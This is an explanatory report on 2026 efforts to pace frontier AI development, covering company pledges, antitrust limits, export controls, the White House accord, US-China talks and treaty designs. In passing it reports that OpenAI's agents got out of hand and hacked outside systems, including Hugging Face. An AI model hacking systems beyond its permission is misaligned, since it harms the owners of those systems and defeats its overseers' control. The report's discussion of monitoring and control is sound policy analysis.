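OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's second essay. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Altman and Brockman also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Their limits would change over time and apply to systems beyond today's, so their proposal would require less of developers now than Amodei's would.

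There is no agreed way to measure capability for any of these rules. Parekh says Amodei credits OpenAI with a new measure based on perplexity. Perplexity usually means the exponential of the loss described earlier, so it measures how well a model predicts text. If a model's loss falls from 2.0 to 1.9, its perplexity falls from about 7.4 to 6.7. A regulator could easily compare two models on the same hidden text. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming or hacking without making it better at predicting text, so a rule based on perplexity alone could miss a dangerous improvement.

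Safety is even harder to measure. Under Amodei's pacing rule, someone has to judge whether a model's safeguards have kept up with its abilities. Lifland thinks contested judgements are unavoidable given the state of the science, but he would rather have a government make them than the companies.

He prefers a cap on the compute that companies use for AI research. Regulators could enforce it without judging whether a model is safe, and it would slow the search for better methods, because researchers need chips for their experiments. But inspectors would have to distinguish chips used for research from chips used to serve customers, and developers can move chips between the two overnight. Regulators would also have to lower the cap over time, because better methods let a developer do more with the same chips.

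### What the companies have done so far

Besides the 14-day wait, Anthropic has postponed the start of pre-training for its next model from November until at least January. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its classifiers, the programs that detect misuse. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some launches slipped as a result.

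In recent months Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards. More than 100 others are now making the same move, including several of its most senior capability leads. A hundred people are about 2% of the 5,567 Anthropic employees listed on LinkedIn in July, but a larger share of the specialists who make its models more capable. Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

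Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland calculates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. Both can be right. Anthropic loses ground to its rivals if its next product is six weeks late, but research at Anthropic and everywhere else continues in the meantime. The supply of chips grows too. If a company's compute grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did, six weeks of waiting gives it

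4^(42/365) ≈ 1.17

times as much compute, or 17% more, to start the postponed run with.

OpenAI took its main voluntary steps earlier, pausing training on its most powerful models in August and again in September, both times after its agents had got out of hand. In November it called for industry-wide standards but announced nothing as specific as Anthropic's wait. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both companies have acknowledged that they lose ground to competitors when they slow down.

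The disadvantage of delaying alone probably explains why Anthropic waits 14 days while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90. A developer in an assurance game can accept a short delay alone and would accept a longer one if its rivals had to do the same. But a developer that wanted to sound responsible without slowing down would also promise a short delay now and a longer one that depends on Congress. Anthropic's actions in January will be the best evidence of which explanation is right. Amodei has said the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security, which leaves Anthropic to judge its own work.

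Shortly before the essay was published, Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Its safety policy's conditional promises to delay appear to start applying at this threshold.

### Why slowing down together may be illegal

US antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, because customers then get less or pay more. A developer can postpone a model on its own for any reason, but if several developers agree to postpone their models, a court may treat them like oil companies that agree to pump less.

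An agreement among companies to slow down may violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The engineers said that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because the Sherman Act of 1890, the main US antitrust law, rests on the assumption that competition is good.

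Amodei therefore wanted the US government to grant a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate on safety. Altman said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for a waiver before working with others on safety. On September 18, six days after the essay, four consumers who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. They claimed that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The plaintiffs built the complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark about the waiver and Altman's reply (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026).

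The consumers have to show that the companies made an agreement, and executives who praise the same essay haven't necessarily made one. The clearest thing OpenAI promised to match was access for evaluators, which doesn't by itself reduce output. Anthropic and OpenAI have also paused at different times and for different stated reasons. But the lawsuit can discourage cooperation even if it fails, because companies' lawyers now know that a friendly public reply to a rival may be cited in a lawsuit.

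An antitrust waiver might be broader than the companies need. In July, Senators Banks and Schiff proposed a narrow exemption for companies that share information about threats (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). That would help them warn one another about dangerous behaviour but wouldn't let them agree on a pace of development. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller says existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. For example, companies can describe a plan to the US Justice Department and ask whether it would object. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao (2026) go further and call the request for an exemption a ruse.

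Guidance from regulators would make it easier for companies to share safety methods and set standards. It would help less with an agreement to train more slowly, which is much closer to what antitrust law forbids. A US antitrust waiver also wouldn't protect the companies from European competition law.

Amodei's November plan largely avoids this problem. If Congress requires every frontier developer to wait 60 days, each one can comply with the law without making an agreement with its rivals. Congress would also have to listen to people outside the companies, which matters to critics who don't trust developers to write their own rules.

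### Whether the companies can be trusted to set the pace

Dave Karpf, who has long studied the manifestos of technology executives, believes Amodei's concern is sincere. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that every part of the September plan benefits Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revise any part that gets in its way. For instance, Amodei wants the government to require tests his company already runs. Karpf adds that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

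Karpf is most convincing on embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators at Anthropic would work beside people with the same skills who earn several times as much, so many would eventually want a job there. If Anthropic's backers paid them equally well, they would hardly be independent. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has.

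METR currently works at Anthropic by invitation. Under the law proposed in the November essay, Anthropic couldn't send its evaluators away, and the government could block the company's models. The problem of pay would remain, although a government could fund the evaluators itself or bar them from joining the companies for a few years.

Other critics think the rules would protect the leading companies from competition. Trent writes that slowing the frontier "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat". Newcomers would have to pay for tests, security and evaluators once they got close to the frontier, and the leaders can afford these more easily. But a waiting period that applies only at the frontier also slows the leaders while others catch up, which makes it a poor way to protect them from competition. Rules about testing and licensing would help established companies much more than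 the waiting period would.

Slowing down also delays the benefits of AI. Amodei feels this personally, because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the risk. Suppose a catastrophe would deprive the world of 50 years of AI's benefits, with each year equally valuable. A delay of five months (0.42 years) is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.42/50, or about 0.8 percentage points. By this calculation, someone who thinks the total risk is below that should oppose the delay. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who puts the risk of extinction above 10%, should accept it if he thinks it would remove at least a tenth of that risk.

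People who take such estimates seriously often think Amodei asks for far too little. Lifland expects making the risk very small to take many years of slowdown, and America's lead over China is much shorter than that. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international deal. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop whether or not anyone follows, because he thinks a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome.

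Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. So he and Häggström disagree mainly about how likely careful development is to fail, but also about whether Anthropic stopping on its own would help. That would slow AI only a little if rivals took Anthropic's customers, researchers and chips, but it might shock governments into acting.

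### Pledges and purchases

On November 9, eight weeks after Amodei called for slower progress, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. The release was consistent with his promise, since he had said that companies would go on training models and that progress would "still seem fast". But it shows how little the September plan constrained Anthropic's products. The larger sacrifices, including the pause in general releases, became public only at the end of the month.

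Google has done less to match its words. Hassabis supported the September essay, but Constantin points out that on November 29 Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in the abilities of its Gemini models. The next day, Amodei asked Congress to put a speed limit on self-improvement. Google may have been careful in how it used AI in its research, but it was presenting faster self-improvement as an achievement.

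None of these pledges limits how much compute a company buys. Three of Anthropic's four main cloud contracts began before the September essay, so they aren't evidence that Amodei ignored his own advice. Only the Microsoft contract began after it. But Anthropic will owe most of its roughly $900 billion in commitments even if it slows down, and its suppliers Amazon and Alphabet still planned to spend more in 2027.

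Developers can add chips and still slow the development of new capabilities if they use the chips to serve customers or to study the safety of existing models. Outsiders can't tell whether they do, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI regularly publishes how it divides its compute between safety, capabilities and customers. Embedded evaluators could report that split without revealing any methods. From early 2027, Anthropic can also cancel its SpaceX contract on 90 days' notice, which would be an affordable way to show that its restraint extends to compute, though SpaceX could then use the chips to train its own models.

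## How governments speed up and restrain the race

The US government could make every American developer slow down at once, but its officials object to pausing. On September 8, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Axios reported. He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters." Yet in the same year the government tightened limits on Chinese companies' access to chips, forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for 19 days, and agreed with Beijing to set up a channel for AI incidents.

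### Whether a pause would hand China the lead

Bessent's objection applies only if the United States pauses alone. Most people who want a pause want China to join it. Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten that even Pause AI, which he considers the most extreme group in the debate, mainly wants a treaty that China would sign too.

How much the United States would lose by pausing alone depends on the size of its lead. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, has argued that stopping alone would give China an enormous advantage. Roussel and colleagues report that it cited Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion as it works toward superintelligence. Amazon alone spent more than that in three months of 2026.

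The United States also has many more chips than China. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips were about a third of China's compute, which implies that China had about 2 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. That was a tenth of the world's total and only slightly more than OpenAI had. By Goldman Sachs's figures, the United States accounts for about 57% of the world's AI investment in 2026. If it had the same share of the chips, it had about 11.5 million, nearly six times as many as China. Chinese companies also rent chips from American cloud providers. Counting even the lowest estimate of these rented chips (670,000) as China's instead of America's would lower the ratio to about four.

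In November 2025, Alexander put the lead at ten to one and calculated how much safety rules would reduce it. He considered laws such as California's SB 53, which make the largest developers publish safety policies, test for catastrophic abilities and report what they find. He guessed that the tests would cost a developer $25 million, about a thousandth of the cost of a $25 billion training run. People at AI companies told him that staff time and delays would bring the total to about 1%. He added another 1% for possible future rules, such as outside audits and location checks on chips. If training became 2% more expensive, a tenfold lead would fall to 10/1.02, or about 9.8.

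Alexander's figures need updating. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* projected that the next generation of training runs would cost $1–10 billion, much less than he assumed, so $25 million of tests would be 0.25% to 2.5% of the cost. Developers have also begun to do more than those laws required. OpenAI's new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the activity it watches. If American developers monitored everything at that rate and Chinese developers monitored nothing, the American compute lead would shrink from 5.8 to one to 4.8 to one.

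The table converts such changes into time with Alexander's rule of thumb that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years.

| Change | Effect on the US lead in compute | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander's safety rules, at 2% of training costs | 1.02 times smaller | 3–6 days |
| Monitoring of all work, at 20% | 1.2 times smaller | 4–8 weeks |
| A six-month pause by the United States alone | no direct effect | up to 6 months |
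| Large sales of advanced chips to China, which cut the lead from 10 to 2 | 5 times smaller | 8–17 months |

The last row uses a projection that Alexander cites from the Institute for Progress, another think tank. The institute projected that in 2026 the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much if smuggling continued, and only about twice as much if the US government allowed large direct sales of chips to China. Some officials and commentators, including David Sacks, an adviser to President Donald Trump, opposed safety rules because of the race with China but supported selling it chips, which by these figures would reduce the US lead more than safety rules would.

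By the same rule, a nearly sixfold lead in compute is worth 9 to 18 months. The actual gap between the best American and Chinese models at the end of 2026 was only some months, probably because Chinese developers copy American methods and train on American models' answers. A six-month pause by the United States alone could therefore use up most of its lead in models, which supports Bessent's objection. The loss might be less than six months, since Chinese developers would have fewer new models to copy. But his objection is weak against testing rules or a delay of a few weeks like Anthropic's.

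Alexander also thinks some safety rules could help the United States stay ahead. SB 53 requires developers to explain how they protect unreleased models from theft, and a stolen model could end that lead in a day. He expects China to compete mainly by applying AI, for example in factories and drones, where rules about frontier models would hardly matter.

### Slowing one side with export controls

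The US government already slows AI development, but only in China. In October 2022 it restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The controls also cover many goods made abroad with American technology, including chips from TSMC's factories in Taiwan. In 2023 the government changed the performance limits to cover more chips. Nvidia designed a weaker chip for China, the H20, to comply, but in April 2025 the government stopped exports of that too. It later granted some licences, but sales under them were tiny by mid-2026.

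These rules left a large gap, because a Chinese company could use Nvidia's chips in a foreign data centre without importing any. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 narrows that gap. Exporters now need a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

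The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). If Moonshot's releases come every 12 months instead of every 6, its newest model will on average be 6 months old instead of 3. That is a real handicap, but Moonshot might keep some access, because Chinese companies may be able to rent chips through intermediaries or from data centres that already have them.

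Congress may tighten the controls further. In December 2026, the House's defence bill included the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. As first introduced, the Overwatch Act would let Congress review and block chip sales to China, much as it can with arms sales, and the Match Act would press allies to adopt American limits on selling chip-making equipment. The Overwatch Act matters most if a president wants to allow more chip sales to China, which Nvidia has lobbied for.

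The safety argument for export controls is that they give leading developers more time. A developer 18 months ahead of its rival can stop to fix a problem, which it could hardly do with a two-week lead. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls", and he sees no contradiction in this. The controls could even give Washington something to offer, since China might accept inspections in return for chips.

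A lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses some of it to be more cautious. Export controls on chips hold back the Chinese developer Moonshot but leave OpenAI and Anthropic as close to each other as before. An American developer that stops for six months can still lose its customers to another.

*A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review around mid-2025, argues that the controls turned a worry about the misuse of AI into a contest between two countries, each convinced that the other wants to dominate it. In that contest, neither will agree on safety rules. The controls also gave Huawei and other Chinese companies a strong reason to rebuild the whole chip supply chain at home, and China retaliated by restricting exports of rare earths and other minerals that Western factories need. The essay quotes Amodei's own 2017 warning that a race with China could create "the perfect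 storm for safety catastrophes to happen".

Its prediction that the controls would rule out progress on safety looks too strong, because in September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents while the controls were still in force. The point about China's chip industry is harder to judge, because nobody can observe what Huawei would have built without the controls. Alexander replies that China has wanted to make its own chips for decades and would do so whatever Washington sold it. Moonshot's reported dependence on foreign data centres suggests that Chinese chips were still a poor substitute in late 2026, and that the controls were therefore still achieving their aim.

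In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race between two teams, both arguments can be right. When the teams can see each other's progress, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between them. If export controls raise the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raise the enmity from 0.4 to 0.6, the safety level stays at 0.5. The controls make the race safer only if they raise the lead by a larger percentage than they raise the enmity.

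### What Washington asks of its own developers

The full title of the US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) begins with "Winning the Race", and speed has remained official policy. But in 2026 the government also began intervening in the release of individual models.

On June 1, the White House issued an executive order on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). It called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement.

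Eleven days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes these events and concludes that developers now need government permission in practice. How they can get it is unclear. In early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

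The episode shows that the US government can quickly stop the use of a frontier model without a new law. That weakens the claim that nobody could enforce a slowdown in the United States. But it is weak evidence that the government could slow research, because a check before release doesn't prevent a developer from training the next model.

The attack on Hugging Face led to a broader but softer measure. On September 29, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the president's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft are not on the list.

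The text is two pages long, including a page of signatures. It calls on companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. Companies should also make sure that their models don't hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
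3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The only reference to enforcement is a remark that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

Nothing in the accord is legally binding. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it, that Trump still opposed federal legislation, and that Congress was deadlocked. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, which might include breaking a public promise, but Trump did not list it among the agencies that would deal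 with misuse of AI.

The signatories disagreed about how much they had done. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord a start, while Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The accord relied on companies policing themselves, but on the same day the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, an internal team alone would not have been enough, and the outside auditor and the board committee are the parts of the accord that matter.

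Trump then created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to follow up. Its leaders are the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). In October it told developers to report rogue behaviour by their models (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In December it agreed on the first deadlines with the six companies. By December 31, 2026, they are to form their monitoring teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and each company should also aim to hold its first board review by then. But the promises are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

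Even if every company keeps every promise, the accord won't slow the race much. It sets no limit on compute, capability or how fast AI may improve itself. The auditors report to each company's own board, so a developer doesn't learn whether its rivals are holding back, which it would need to know to hold back safely itself. The accord could still prevent some accidents by making companies watch their models more closely.

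Trump signed a voluntary safety pact with AI CEOs and, on the same day, backed a rapid expansion of data centres despite opposition from nearby residents, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Of the two policies, only the expansion affects how much compute the companies will have.

### What the United States and China have agreed

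After Xi Jinping's three-day visit to Washington in late September 2026, both governments said in writing that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue about AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The Chinese statement was a page long and gave few details. The White House had its own name for the talks, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

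Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that it must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Xi's statement is weak evidence against Bessent's confidence that China would never slow down, because a government that intended to race would also have good reason to say it.

An incident channel could be useful in a crisis. If American AI agents broke into Chinese computers, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, the US government could quickly explain that nobody had ordered an attack. But the channel places no restrictions on either country, and each government decides what to report. It could help each side learn of the other's accidents sooner without revealing anything about the other's progress.

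When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, their governments put less in writing than before. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", a phrase each side can interpret as it likes. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) compares the two accounts. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reports no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

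By December 2026 the two governments had agreed in writing to talk and verbally on a principle, but neither had promised to limit training, compute or the automation of AI research. The talks may still matter because in an assurance game each side has to believe that the other would keep a deal, and officials who have never discussed AI together have little basis for that belief.

Britain wants to bring in more countries. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. His office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. *Britain prioritises international agreement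 on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham indicated international principles should come before a British AI law, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September.

The G20 is a sensible place to seek a compact, since its members include the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and the European Union. These members have most of the frontier developers and much of the chip supply chain, though Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced chips, isn't a member. But the G20 works by consensus, and the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said in New Delhi that "we totally reject global governance of AI", as Common Dreams reported. A compact that the United States could sign would probably resemble the accord, with more signatories but no more binding. Agreement on the four topics Burnham named would not limit the pace of development.

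### Designs for a binding deal

Several groups have worked out what a binding limit might look like. Their designs differ most in who would enforce it.

| Design | What it limits | Who enforces it | Against whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty with a compute cap | the size of training runs | an international authority and its member states | any developer or state that exceeds the cap |
| Deterrence by sabotage | one state's bid to dominate others through AI | each state for itself | rival states and their developers |
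| Plan A | compute used for AI research | the US and Chinese governments | their own developers, with each government checking the other |

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superintelligence, is an example of the first design. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. An inspector then only has to show how large a training run was, which is much easier than proving what its developer intended.

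A cap of this kind has to be lowered repeatedly as training methods improve. Suppose the treaty allows 10^26 operations, about what 100,000 H100s perform in a month. If methods keep improving threefold a year, a run of that size will produce a much more capable model in three years. To hold capability at the original level, the authority would by then have to lower the cap to 10^26 / 3^3, or about 4 × 10^24. It would also have to count the compute used for reinforcement learning and for any earlier model that a developer had built on. Otherwise, developers could split one large run into several permitted ones.

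The United States would also object to giving up its lead, since a cap would stop the leaders while the followers caught up. If the treaty later collapsed, the two sides would start racing again from about the same position. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, rivals who can see each other's progress take the fewest precautions when they are level. The authority would need enough power to prevent such a collapse, and large states rarely give an international body that much power over them.

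The second design needs no treaty. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang set it out in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that if one state makes an aggressive attempt to dominate the world through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. The rivals could start with covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, bomb data centres. Knowing this should deter each state from trying. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this deterrence "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

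A credible threat to destroy the gains from racing can turn the prisoner's dilemma described earlier into an assurance game, in which each side prefers to pace as long as the other does. In the original game, a developer gets 4 by racing against a rival that paces and 3 if both pace. If the chance that the rival would discover the race and destroy its gains is more than 25%, racing is worth less than 4 × 0.75 = 3.

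It is hard for a state to know when to attack. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see, but a state considering sabotage of a rival's AI project has to guess what the rival is about to build. Suppose a rival's dominance would do a state 100 units of harm, and successful sabotage, including the rival's response, would do it 10. Sabotage is then worthwhile once the state believes the rival has more than a 10% chance of being about to succeed. At that threshold, nine out of ten attacks would hit a project that was no threat. *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns of this danger, and adds that if Beijing were convinced that American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, whose factories make their chips.

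Sabotage would also work badly against a project that was undiscovered or spread over dozens of sites. The threat of sabotage deters only a bid for dominance. Two states might tolerate each other's steady commercial progress for years, and either could lose control of its AI in that time without giving the other a reason to attack.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) relies on inspection rather than threats. The United States and China would limit how much compute their developers use for research, require them to publish their findings, and inspect each other's chips. The two governments with the most power over frontier developers would enforce the plan, and they wouldn't need to be on good terms to do so. Publishing research should also reduce each side's fear that the other has made a secret breakthrough.

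Either government could leave the deal, however, and would keep its data centres if it did. Plan A would therefore last only while both preferred it to racing. A new president might prefer to race, or one side might decide that its AI was now good enough to win before the other could respond. Inspectors could warn of a breach, but the only penalty would be that the other side started racing too. That would be enough to deter a breach in an assurance game but not in a prisoner's dilemma, so the plan depends on both governments fearing a loss of control more than they want to win. Bessent's remark that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead suggests that in September 2026 the US government, at least, cared more about winning.

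The two governments couldn't carry out Plan A right away even if they wanted to, because the tools for checking what a chip has been computing need another one to two years of development. In July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support that kind of work, but the accord their employers signed in September doesn't mention it.
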